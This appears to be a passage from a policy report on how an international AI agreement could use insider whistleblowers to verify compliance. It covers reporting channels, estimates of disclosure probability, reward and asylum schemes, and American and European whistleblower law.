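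Interviews inside Iraq went badly at first. UN News' *Iraqi personnel decline UN request for private interviews* quotes a spokesman as saying that two people had refused to speak without a witness. By early 2003 UNMOVIC had requested private interviews with 13 people and held none, according to UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*. These refusals revealed little about weapons, because a scientist would have wanted a witness whether or not he had a secret, to show the regime that he had neither revealed one nor invented one.

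Iraq later appeared to encourage people to be interviewed alone. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that ten of the 38 people asked for interviews had accepted the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. He still thought it was hard to rule out pressure on witnesses inside Iraq, and he planned to request interviews abroad. Blix (2003), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, records that all the inspectors left on 18 March, the day before the war began. They had not taken any Iraqis abroad for interviews.

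Interviews abroad would have offered more privacy, but they could also have tempted people to exaggerate. Someone who wanted to leave Iraq with his family would have had the same reason as Curveball to tell an interesting story. An honest scientist who said that the weapons no longer existed might have been disbelieved, as Kamel was.

The inspectors could have learned a great deal about Curveball from his former supervisors, but only by asking about him by name, and the CIA feared that the regime would kill his family in Iraq if it identified him.

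## Reporting channels that an AI agreement could guarantee

The Iraqi scientists who refused private interviews had good reason to, because the regime would have known who had accepted one. An agreement on AI could reduce this danger by putting insiders in regular contact with the verifier before anyone has a violation to report. Specialists in nuclear disarmament have worked on related ideas since the 1950s.

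### Citizens as inspectors

In *Societal Verification*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993) used the title term for monitoring that involves the whole community, as opposed to inspections and instruments that need experts. He thought technical methods were good enough for treaties that only reduce nuclear arsenals, but not for a treaty to abolish them, because a state that hid even a few weapons could blackmail everyone else. He therefore wanted the abolition treaty to make reporting a violation to an international authority every citizen's right and duty, and to require each state to write this into its own law.

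Rotblat drew on older proposals. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had drafted a revision of the UN Charter under which anyone who knew of a violation would have to tell a UN inspection service, and no nation could penalise them for it. Lewis Bohn wanted every government to make it a crime to keep a violation secret from the inspectors. A government's failure to publicise this law would be a major violation.

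Rotblat was encouraged by a 1958 opinion poll in which at least half of the respondents in each of the six countries surveyed said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Scientists and engineers were the most willing, at 84% against 69% for everyone else, though they made up only about 1.5% of the samples. But the respondents risked nothing by saying yes, and all of them lived in democracies. Rotblat acknowledged the general view that citizen reporting would fail under a dictatorship. He replied that the treaty would put monitoring offices inside such countries, and that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

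He also worried that a government planning to cheat could discredit the system by flooding it with false reports. He suggested ignoring anonymous reports, checking the good faith of everyone else who came forward, and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. These measures would keep out many false reports, but they would also exclude reports from the people who had the most to fear.

Later writers extended the term to cover new technology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* is about using social media, big data and commercial satellite images to supplement governments' own checks. Bansak (2012) was not completely optimistic about such methods. They can rarely check commitments on AI use, so the older idea of reports from insiders is more relevant to those commitments.

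The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty that the United Nations circulated as a General Assembly document, turns that idea into clauses. People must report violations to an international agency, and this duty overrides national security laws and employment contracts. A state may not arrest, prosecute or try anyone for reporting. If a national authority rules against someone because of what they told the agency, they can appeal to the agency, whose decision is final. The draft also provides for asylum and, in bracketed text, payment.

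Another clause allows the agency to exempt people who took part in a violation from punishment if they confess before it hears of the violation from another source. The decision depends on how serious the violation was and whether its consequences can still be reversed. An AI agreement would need a similar clause, because the officers who know most about skipped reviews are often the ones who skipped them.

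The clause that overrides secrecy laws would be much harder to copy. If nuclear weapons are illegal, a hidden warhead is the violation, and the state has no legitimate interest in keeping it secret. But an army that has promised human review of strikes is still allowed to use targeting software and keep its targets secret. A file showing that nobody reviewed a strike may also show whom the army was watching and how. Few governments would let individual officers decide when to hand over such a file.

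### Regular visits to the verifier

Baker and colleagues have designed a channel through which staff could report violations without taking many secrets with them. The large computing projects they had in mind typically involve hundreds of people. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The state and the verifier agree on what staff may disclose and what the verifier may ask. Staff may describe a violation in general terms and say where to look, but may not hand over models, data or code.
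2. The state identifies the relevant staff. The verifier checks the list against publications and social media, compares the number of names with the usual size of such teams, and tests whether people have the knowledge their jobs require.
3. The state regularly sends these people to a building that the verifier has secured, perhaps near their offices.
4. Every visit lasts equally long, whether or not the visitor has something to report.
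5. During the visit, employees look at the parts of the state's declarations that concern their own work and say whether these match what they know.

The visits take place in person because encrypted messages do not protect someone whose screen is on camera or whose computer the state has tampered with. Colleagues go too, so a visit is not suspicious in itself. The visits would take a modest amount of time for a project of this size. If 500 people each spent half an hour in the building twice a year, the total would be 500 hours. Companies such as the chipmaker TSMC, with around 100,000 employees, would have to send only the most relevant staff. Other staff could use anonymous internet services if nobody was watching them closely.

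The fifth step keeps the state's declarations hidden from the verifier, since they may contain confidential code or show how the state divides computing power among its projects. Baker and colleagues suggest that the state load the declarations onto an ordinary computer for the employee to read. Representatives of both sides supervise the room but cannot see the screen. The verifier may copy only a *cryptographic hash*, a short string that is computed from the files and would change if anyone altered them. By comparing hashes, the verifier can confirm that the employee saw the same declaration that the state made elsewhere.

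This step would help even when employees do not know they have worked on anything forbidden. An engineer who worked on a large training run would notice if the declaration left it out. The step would also make concealment harder on the conscience, because employees who might never seek out an inspector would have to lie to one.

Builders, guards, chip suppliers and finance staff might all know about a violation such as a hidden data centre. A state that wanted to tamper with monitoring equipment would probably need hardware security specialists. One academic told Baker and colleagues that there were perhaps 100 to 200 of these specialists in the United States, counting graduate students, so a verifier might be able to give most of the leading ones a chance to report.

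Equal-length visits protect people only if many of them could have made the report. If three engineers knew about a secret training run, all three would be under suspicion once the verifier asked about it. The visits also wouldn't help if everyone who knew was loyal enough to lie.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with whistleblower clauses. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and restricts some research.

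The draft treaty's whistleblower clauses are meant to fill a perceived gap in nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency's system encourages internal reporting, but nothing in it or in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would protect an informant whose government retaliated. The draft covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives and associates put at risk by a disclosure. It prohibits retaliation, from dismissal to imprisonment, and treats any mistreatment of a whistleblower as a violation of the treaty.

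| | Model Nuclear Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must insiders report? | Yes | No, but the treaty protects them if they do | No, but the verifier asks them regularly |
| Secrecy rules | The duty to report overrides them | Contract terms that limit protected disclosures are void | The two sides agree in advance on what staff may say |
| Way to report | To the agency or a national authority | Secure channels run by the coalition and by each state | Visits to the verifier's building |
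| Main safeguard against retaliation | Immunity, and appeal to the agency | Retaliation is a treaty violation | The state cannot tell who reported |

The first two approaches prohibit a state from punishing whistleblowers, while Baker and colleagues try to keep it from identifying them. A treaty could do both, and the legal protections would matter most when a report is so specific that its source is easy to guess.

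Some of MIRI's other clauses could undermine the protection. The coalition's technical body must keep whistleblowers' identities secret, but it must also give the United States and China all the information it receives that bears on compliance, unfiltered. A Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese project would therefore go to Beijing. Even if the report left out the engineer's name, its details might identify them.

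The draft also allows the United States and China to interview researchers, but a researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An official in the room would protect the state's secrets but discourage the candour the interview was meant to produce. Baker and colleagues' arrangement protects candour better because the supervisors cannot see the screen.

A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, in which the state must open a suspected site within 24 hours. The draft requires consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. *Article X*, If Anyone Builds It's web version of the same clauses, requires only a majority, but in a council of two that would still mean both members.

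The 24-hour limit suits the violations MIRI worries about, since moving thousands of chips takes time. It suits violations of use commitments less well. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its call archive out of the Netherlands within days, and an army could delete a review log in minutes.

### Soldiers and police

MIRI's clauses concern training, chips, research and other activities that could lead to human extinction, so they would not obviously protect an officer who reported that nobody was checking a target list. Baker and colleagues' rules concern models, data and code in large-scale computing. Only some of their methods would also work for military or police uses of AI.

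Asking staff to check a declaration would probably carry over best to an AI agreement. A state could declare, for example, that last month an officer in a certain unit examined the underlying intelligence for every target the unit's software proposed. Another officer in that unit could confirm or deny this without naming a target or an intelligence source. The Israeli officer B., who spent 20 seconds reviewing each name from Lavender, could have contradicted such a declaration, but not one that said only that humans were "involved". The declaration would therefore have to describe something an ordinary member of the unit could observe.

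The visits would be the hardest part to negotiate. Counter-intelligence services exist largely to prevent private meetings between officers and a rival's officials, and a verifier could use the visits to recruit spies. Even a list of the relevant staff would be valuable to a rival, because many states keep the names of intelligence officers secret. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries as interviewers. This might make recruitment less likely, but the interviewers would still work for the other side. In wartime, officers might also be unable to leave their posts, so a visit might have to wait until they returned home, when it could still establish what had happened but would be too late to stop it.

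Limits on disclosure would also work less well in a targeting unit than in a computing project. An employee of a computing project can reveal that a forbidden training run took place without revealing the resulting model, but in a targeting unit, the information that would prove a violation is often the same information that must stay secret. An officer might be allowed to give only a unit, a month and the word "no". The verifier would then know where to look, but would have only weak evidence if the state denied the claim.

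The verifier would then have to follow up. Baker and colleagues propose that it first request clarification, then conduct a focused investigation, and use more intrusive methods only if doubts remain. For a targeting unit, the last step might mean letting auditors compare a sample of strikes with the review logs and report only whether the declaration was true. Baker and colleagues discuss restricting how much information auditors can pass on, and cite Harack and colleagues for an extreme option, physically isolating auditors who volunteer for it. A government might accept such an audit for old operations whose details no longer mattered.

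Harack and colleagues are probably right to be pessimistic about whistleblower systems that rely on serving intelligence officers reporting to a hostile verifier. Their pessimism is less convincing for civilians who work with an intelligence unit. Employees of a cloud provider already work outside the army's chain of command, and Microsoft's staff were among the sources for the Unit 8200 story. Such employees could attend regular visits even if no officer did, if the agreement also released them from secrecy rules attached to foreign security clearances. They would know about storage, software and support requests, but rarely about what an officer did before approving a strike.

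Police forces fall in between. Many officers work under their own names, and much of what they know eventually comes out in court. A democratic government might let them tell an independent body whether they had arrested someone solely because software flagged that person. In Xinjiang, where the authorities watched foreign diplomats during their visits, few officers would believe that a visit to a verifier was private.

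### What silence proves

Suppose a channel exists and nobody uses it. How far this should reassure the verifier depends on how many people would know about a violation and how likely each would be to report it. Let *n* be the number of insiders who know, *t* the number of years, and *p* the chance that any one of them discloses the violation in a given year. One insider stays silent for a year with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, all of them stay silent for the whole period with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *nt* times. So:

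**P(at least one disclosure) = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt)**

Nobody knows *p* for secret AI projects. The first column of results below uses an illustrative 0.1% a year. The others use the highest and lowest estimates from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016).

| Insiders who know | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.0245% | *p* = 0.0004% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 85 (core contributors to GPT-4) | 23% | 6% | 0.1% |
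| 500 | 78% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 1,254 (all contributors to Gemini) | 98% | 60% | 1.5% |

*Chance of at least one disclosure in three years.*

The contributor numbers come from Baker and colleagues, who counted the people credited in developers' papers on their models, including 529 for Meta's Llama 3. The figures are only a rough guide to *n*, because companies define contributors differently and usually leave out builders, suppliers and product staff, and because a contributor might not know about a violation.

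Silence is useful evidence of compliance when many people would know about a violation. A verifier might initially put the probability of a violation at 20%. If *p* is 0.1% and there are no false reports, three years of silence from 500 potential witnesses would lower that estimate to about 5%, while silence from 20 would lower it only to 19%. At Grimes's lowest value for *p*, even silence from 500 would barely change the estimate.

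Disclosures can also take a long time. With 500 insiders and a *p* of 0.1%, the verifier would have a 50% chance of hearing from someone within about 17 months, but only a 4% chance within the first month. If a practice lasts a few weeks, as the Israeli army's mass bombing of junior militants reportedly did, it will often be over before anyone reports it.

### Grimes's estimate

Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that conspiracies on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon be exposed. He estimated *p* from three real secrets that had come out: the NSA's PRISM programme, flawed forensic science at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. He assumed that each secret had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and calculated *p* from that. This gave 4.09 disclosures per million people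 per year for PRISM and 245 for the FBI case. He used the lower figure to avoid being accused of exaggerating how often people talk.

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that three cases are far too few and that the numbers of people involved were guesses. All three cases involved large American institutions. The sample also excludes secrets that never came out, and including them would lower the estimate. Grimes acknowledged that this bias was possible but thought his other assumptions more than offset it.

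Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed an equation that gave wrong results when the number of insiders changed over time, an error Robbins also criticised. The error does not affect the calculation here, because *n* is constant. Grimes's formula also never allows for more than one expected leak a year, so even a secret shared by a million people would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. This limit makes no practical difference for 500 people and such a low *p*.

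Robbins's complaint about the numbers of people matters much more. For PRISM, Grimes used 30,000, the NSA's entire staff, although he recognised that far fewer probably knew about the programme. If only 120 did, the same method would give a *p* of about 0.1%, the illustrative value in the table. The two values of *p* can therefore describe the same leak with different counts of insiders. A verifier who multiplies Grimes's 4 in a million by the 500 people who know about a violation will underestimate the chance of a disclosure, because that rate is an average over thousands of people who had nothing to disclose.

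The cases in earlier sections suggest that *p* also varies widely between countries. If 5,000 people worked on the Soviet biological programme for 18 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, the rate was one major disclosure in 90,000 person-years, or about 11 per million person-years. In Israel, six intelligence officers talked to Yuval Abraham about Lavender within six months. If 3,000 people knew the same things, the rate was 0.4% a year, several hundred times higher. The figures of 5,000 and 3,000 are guesses, and both cases are known only because somebody talked, but the difference is so large that a single value of *p* for all states would be useless. The 1958 poll doesn't provide a usable value either, because if half of all insiders really reported what they knew, a group of 20 would stay silent less than once in a million times.

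### When insiders are not independent

The formula is most misleading when the same cause keeps everyone quiet. A state might recruit only loyalists, or frighten the whole unit by arresting one person. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state has done this so well that nobody will talk, and a 50% chance that each of 500 insiders has the usual 0.1% chance of disclosing each year. The chance of at least one disclosure in three years is then 39%, half the earlier figure, and adding insiders could not raise it above 50%. The verifier who started at 20% would still be at 13% after three years of silence, compared with 5% if the insiders had been independent.

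Good evidence that people feel free to speak is therefore worth more than a long list of potential witnesses. Staff provide some of this evidence when they use the channel for small matters, such as correcting an error in a declaration. If hundreds of people visit the building for years and all agree with every line of the declaration, the verifier should wonder whether someone coached them.

Reports also need a verifier who believes them, and Hussein Kamel did not find one. So *p* should be the chance of a disclosure that the verifier would act on.

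### Fewer witnesses

A reporting channel can make up for a small number of insiders only by greatly raising the chance that each one reports. For 20 insiders to have the same 78% chance of producing a disclosure as 500, each would have to be about 25 times as likely to report, with a chance of roughly 2.5% a year.

Automation will probably make this problem worse. Baker and colleagues note that AI is increasingly able to do software engineering and AI research, so a state might need fewer people for a forbidden project. If a team shrank from 500 people to 50, the chance of a disclosure within three years would fall from 78% to 14% at a *p* of 0.1%. The fall could be steeper, because the state could choose the 50 people it trusts most.

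Published contributor lists do not yet show a clear decline in team size. According to Scher and colleagues, OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and 470 for GPT-5. The lists for two Chinese models were shorter, at 199 people for DeepSeek-V3 and 168 for Kimi K2. Scher and colleagues also quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget to develop a leading model. Teams can grow while the number of indispensable people stays small, and a state that wanted secrecy would start with those people.

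In targeting, software often replaces the people who would have witnessed a violation. About 300 soldiers reportedly worked in Israel's "target factory". If all of them knew of a violation, the chance that at least one of them would disclose it within three years would be 59% at the same *p*. If better software let 30 soldiers do the work, the chance would be 9%. Those who lost their posts might still report that reviews had stopped, but they would not know what happened after they left.

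Baker and colleagues expect that organisations will still have human leaders, that data centres will still need people to build and maintain them, and that people will still oversee AI systems, especially where rules require it. They also say AI systems working as engineers could be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this behaviour or never train it in, but the people who did so would be potential whistleblowers. On a classified military network, those people might be a handful of trusted engineers, and the AI could not contact a verifier unless the state gave it a way to.

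The wording of a use commitment also affects the number of witnesses. If a state promises only that a human will be involved, a single commander can satisfy the promise, and only he may know how carefully he looked. If the state promises that two officers from different units will each examine the intelligence behind every target, and then skips the examinations, many officers would notice that nobody had asked them to do one.

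## Rewards, asylum and legal protection for people who report

A verifier with few potential witnesses needs each of them to be much more willing to talk. A safe place to report helps, but insiders also think about their salaries, their families and the risk of prison. An agreement could offer them money, asylum or legal protection at home. Each offer appeals to different people and gives some of them a reason to lie.

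### What moved thirty whistleblowers

Official programmes keep their informants' names secret, so there is little public data on why people report. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one compiled by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each case in interviews and press reports.

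Government bodies were responsible for the wrongdoing in 43% of the cases, and intelligence was the most common industry, so the sample is more relevant to state secrecy than a set of corporate fraud cases would be. However, 73% of the cases come from the United States.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases | Why the figure may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, alone or with others | At least 87% | People like to give noble reasons for what they did |
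| Hoped for money | 27% | Only four used a legal process that could have paid them |
| Held a grudge | At least 33% | Many cases lack evidence either way |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% | Retaliation helps to make a case famous |
| Feared retaliation | 43–83% | The most frightened people never report |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% | People who are sure that nobody will act never report |
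| Sought anonymity | 13% | Anonymous informants rarely become famous |

The ranges allow for missing information. The lower figure applies if none of the unclear cases had the feature, and the upper figure applies if all of them did.

Everyone in the sample reported, and the reports succeeded, so the data can't show directly what separates people who speak from people who stay silent. Suppose 100 insiders fear retaliation and ten of them report, while 20 others feel safe and ten of them report. Fear cuts the reporting rate from 50% to 10%, but a study of only the whistleblowers would find that half were afraid and could miss this effect. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting what was known about colleagues who had kept quiet, but there was little such evidence.

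In an earlier study, 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. This makes the 87% more believable, though those people had also come forward. The sample of 30 is also small, so even among famous cases, a count of 17 is compatible with a true retaliation rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

The anonymity figure is the least useful for a verifier. Three of the four people who sought anonymity had disclosed American government secrets, and two of those three, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were identified. People who reveal state secrets may well want anonymity more than the average whistleblower does.

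### How a percentage reward works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which received the complaint about Google's work for an Israeli contractor, pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. In the 2024 financial year it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, or one for roughly every 530 tips. Cases can take years, so this ratio isn't the success rate of that year's tips, but an informant can't count on being paid. The office that sorts the tips has 30 to 50 employees, so each would have to handle two or three every working day.

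Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, perhaps with a higher percentage. They rely on Yehonatan Givati's economic model, in which the best reward rises with the violator's expected gain and with what the informant stands to lose. Both can be very large in AI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company, though OpenAI backed down. A 10% reward would match that amount only if the fine were about $20 million, and a 30% reward only if it were about $6.7 million. If the informant had a one-in-ten chance of an award, the fines would have to be ten times as large.

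The reward must be smaller than the fine. If a company were fined $10 million and the informant received $12 million, the two could arrange a violation, report it and share a profit of $2 million. With a reward of 30% of the fine, the same plan would lose them $7 million.

Critics worry that rewards encourage false tips. Beri and Baker reply that the success rate of false tips matters, rather than their number. Suppose a company would gain $20 million by breaking a rule and would then face a 30% chance of a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $30 million, more than the company would gain. But if false tips gave honest companies a 15% chance of the same fine, obeying the rule would cost $15 million on average, while breaking it would cost only $10 million after subtracting the gain. An office that often believes false tips therefore weakens the reason to comply. The reply is sound for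 an office that can demand documents and question witnesses, but a verifier with no access to a foreign army's files will find it much harder to keep false tips from succeeding.

Another objection is that money could weaken moral motives. An engineer who would have reported out of conscience might hesitate for fear of seeming to do it for cash. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found conflicting evidence on this but concluded that, overall, rewards make people more likely to report. The pharmaceutical whistleblowers offer some reassurance, because they could expect 15% to 25% of the money recovered and still gave integrity as their main reason, though they might have said this even if money had mattered more.

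### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a bill in the US Congress, would follow the SEC's model by paying people who tell the Commerce Department about illegal exports, especially of advanced AI chips to American adversaries. According to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, new penalties would probably cover the scheme's cost.

According to Lawfare, the department needs insiders because it reportedly hesitates to fine a company without evidence that the company knew about the violation. Outsiders can find the chips but can rarely prove what the company knew. When the research firm TechInsights noticed that a Huawei chip seemed to come from TSMC's factories, TSMC reported the violation to American authorities, but millions of chips had already gone to China.

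The version that came before the U.S. Senate (2026) on 20 May would give an informant 10% to 30% of the fine the government collected. Foreigners would qualify. Informants could report anonymously but might have to give their names to be paid, and they would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible.

A verifier that copied these terms would reward only information that arrives "voluntarily, without any request" from an official. Baker and his colleagues propose regular visits at which the verifier questions everyone, so an engineer who answered honestly there would not qualify for the reward that a colleague could get by writing in unasked.

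The bill also usually denies awards for information obtained by breaking American federal or state criminal law. It has no such rule for foreign law, so a Chinese employee who broke Chinese secrecy laws could still qualify. The US government would probably object if China made the same offer to staff at American defence contractors.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner. A House committee had approved its own version in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The bill does not appear to have become law. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* lists three chip bills as part of the Senate's annual defence bill, and this one is not among them.

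### When the violator is a state

An army is hard to fine. A state caught skipping its promised reviews might face a diplomatic protest or a suspended agreement, neither of which produces money to share with the person who reported it. Governments could fund the reward directly, as the US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme does when it pays for information on terrorists and foreign hackers. The parties to an AI agreement could also set up a joint fund, or each could deposit a sum that it would lose after a violation. A deposit would work most like a fine, but a powerful state is unlikely to let anyone else decide when it must forfeit a large sum.

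A fixed prize also removes the safeguard against collusion. If a fund offered $5 million for proof that a targeting unit had skipped its reviews, an officer could arrange for the unit to skip some, report it and split the money with colleagues, none of whom would pay a fine. The rules would have to exclude people who arranged a violation but not those who went along with it. People who went along are often the best witnesses, and between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit in what they reported.

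It is also hard to decide who should judge a tip. The SEC pays after a legal case in which the accused could respond. If an international fund waited for a formal finding against a state, a state that could veto the finding could also block the payment. If the fund paid as soon as a report seemed credible, it would reward convincing stories, including false ones like Curveball's. A workable compromise might be to pay once inspectors, documents or another witness confirmed specific facts, such as the date a unit's review log stopped. The people who questioned the informant should not decide on the payment, because they may have come to believe the informant.

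If the fund paid only for reports of violations, even an impartial judge would receive biased evidence. An officer who truthfully said that every review took place would get nothing. Hussein Kamel told inspectors that Iraq's weapons were gone, and a bounty for hidden weapons would have given him a reason to say the opposite. A fund that paid for confirmed access and accurate answers, whatever they were, would not create this temptation. It would cost more, though, because most accurate answers would concern complying states.

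The inspected state may regard any payment as a bribe for spying. A few differences could make a reward look less like one:

- The parties would agree in advance on which facts an informant may disclose and publish the amounts on offer.
- A joint body would pay, not a rival's intelligence service.
- The informant would report what he or she already knew, and nobody would send them back to collect more.

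These rules would help an honest government tell the two apart, but they would not bind a prosecutor unless the state also changed its own secrecy law. They would be easiest to accept if they applied to both sides, so that American officers could collect rewards for reporting on the United States.

Spending a reward can also attract attention, for example if an officer suddenly buys a flat, so the fund might have to hold the money until he leaves the service or the country.

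Percentage rewards could still work for reports about a state's suppliers. An agreement could oblige each government to fine its own companies for knowingly supporting a forbidden use, and to give informants a share of the fine. A Microsoft engineer who reported the storage of intercepted calls could then have qualified for a reward, much as an informant on chip smuggling would.

### Visas, asylum and families

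A safe life abroad is probably worth more than a cash reward to someone who works for an authoritarian state, because money is of little use in prison and doesn't protect relatives whom the state can threaten. The Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik asked Britain for asylum, not a reward. Beri and Baker recommend witness protection for informants who face violence, noting that at least 13% of their sample received death threats. They also suggest S visas, which the United States gives to foreigners who help its law enforcement agencies.

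S visas would need changes to suit this purpose. The law allows up to 200 a year for people with information about criminal organisations and 50 for people with information about terrorism. An officer who knew that his army had broken a promise about AI would fit neither description well. A separate law lets the CIA bring up to 100 people a year, including family members, into the United States on national security grounds. This route would suit the officer better, but using a CIA programme would confirm his government's suspicion that he was a spy.

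Informants may not qualify for ordinary asylum. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as religion or political opinion. A government that wants an informant back will call the case a normal prosecution for revealing secrets, and a court may have to decide whether the disclosure was a political act. An agreement could avoid this dispute by naming states that promise to admit informants. Neutral countries would be the best candidates, because a witness who settles in a rival state is easier to dismiss as its agent.

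Offering relocation also gives people a reason to invent things, and more people may want to emigrate than know anything useful. Suppose that an offer of visas attracts nine fabricators for every genuine insider. If checks on jobs, colleagues and dates pass 90% of the insiders and 5% of the fabricators, two-thirds of the people who pass will be genuine, up from one in ten before the checks. The verifier would still have to test what each insider said. It could reduce the temptation to exaggerate by basing visa decisions on the person's confirmed access and the danger they face, not on how serious the alleged violation is.

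A scientist may not dare to speak while his wife and children are still in the country, but the state may notice if they leave first. Before the first full interview, a verifier could settle which relatives it would take and who would pay for them, to avoid the problems that worried Hans Blix in Iraq.

A witness who emigrates also stops learning what their former unit is doing. This would matter more for an officer in a targeting unit, where the rules can change within days, than it did for Pasechnik, whose evidence about laboratories and germ strains stayed useful for years. Relocation is therefore better for proving a past violation than for checking whether a state is keeping a current promise. In democracies, many insiders would prefer not to leave. The Israeli officers who talked about Lavender relied on journalists to keep their names secret, and people in their position might gain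 more from legal protection at home.

### What American and European law protects

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would forbid employers to punish current and former employees and contractors for reporting AI dangers. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill offers no rewards, but a worker who lost a job in retaliation could get it back with double the lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

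The clause on danger matters because an AI system can be dangerous without being illegal, and most American whistleblower protections for private employees concern specific kinds of lawbreaking. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote.

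California's SB 53 protects employees of large AI companies who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had reduced the number of people it covers. The law covers only reports of catastrophic danger, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It would not protect an engineer who reported that the military was using a model carelessly but legally.

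In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool that lets people in the European Union anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) explains that the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which prohibits retaliation, was due to cover such reports from 2 August 2026. This could help someone who knows about a police force's use of AI, because the Act restricts several police uses. But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

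### Where secrecy removes the protection

Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts. An employee who gives classified information to someone without the right to receive it usually commits a crime, and the bill contains no exception for this. The bill also protects only reports made to American regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the employer, so it would not cover a report to an international verifier. It defines an employer as a person or organisation "engaged in commerce", which seems to leave out the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

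Other laws cover some of those people but limit whom they may tell. The Whistleblower Protection Act, the main US statute for federal employees, excludes the CIA, the NSA and the DIA. Staff at these agencies can take serious concerns to an inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, and through that office to the intelligence committees of Congress. Separate rules forbid retaliation, but staff must generally pursue complaints of retaliation inside the government, not in court. A similar law protects soldiers who report to inspectors general or Congress.

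| Person in the United States | What they might know about use | Where the law fails them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer at an AI company | What a model can do and how it fails | Grassley's bill has not passed, and SB 53 covers few people |
| Cloud engineer with a security clearance | What a military customer stores and asks for | Even Grassley's bill would not protect an unlawful disclosure of secrets |
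| NSA analyst | How staff act on the software's results | Protection covers only official channels |
| Officer in a targeting unit | Whether anyone reviewed a strike | Protection covers only official channels |

Official reporting channels can work when one unit breaks rules that the government wants to enforce, but they are much less useful to a verifier when the government has approved the violation, because the inspector general works for that government.

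Trade secret law offers a different model that lawmakers could follow. Since 2016, American law has given immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. This lets people report wrongdoing without making the secret public. But the official must be federal, state or local, so the immunity would not clearly cover an engineer who went straight to an international verifier.

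European human rights law gives intelligence staff more protection, at least after the fact. Constantin Bucur worked in the Romanian intelligence service's department for monitoring telephone calls, where he noticed irregularities that suggested unlawful tapping of journalists, politicians and business people. His superior reprimanded him for raising them, and a member of the parliamentary committee overseeing the service advised him to go public. In May 1996 he played recordings at a press conference, and a military court later gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence.

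In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression. The court used six tests from its earlier judgment in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008):

1. Did the person have another effective way to report?
2. Did the public have a strong interest in the information?
3. Was the information authentic?
4. How much damage did the disclosure do?
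5. Did the person act in good faith?
6. How severe was the punishment?

Bucur passed the first test because Romania had no procedure for such reports and his own superiors were involved. If an AI agreement created a good confidential channel, an officer who went to the press instead would find that test harder to pass. The channel could weaken the legal position of people who distrusted it, unless the agreement also protected them when the channel failed.

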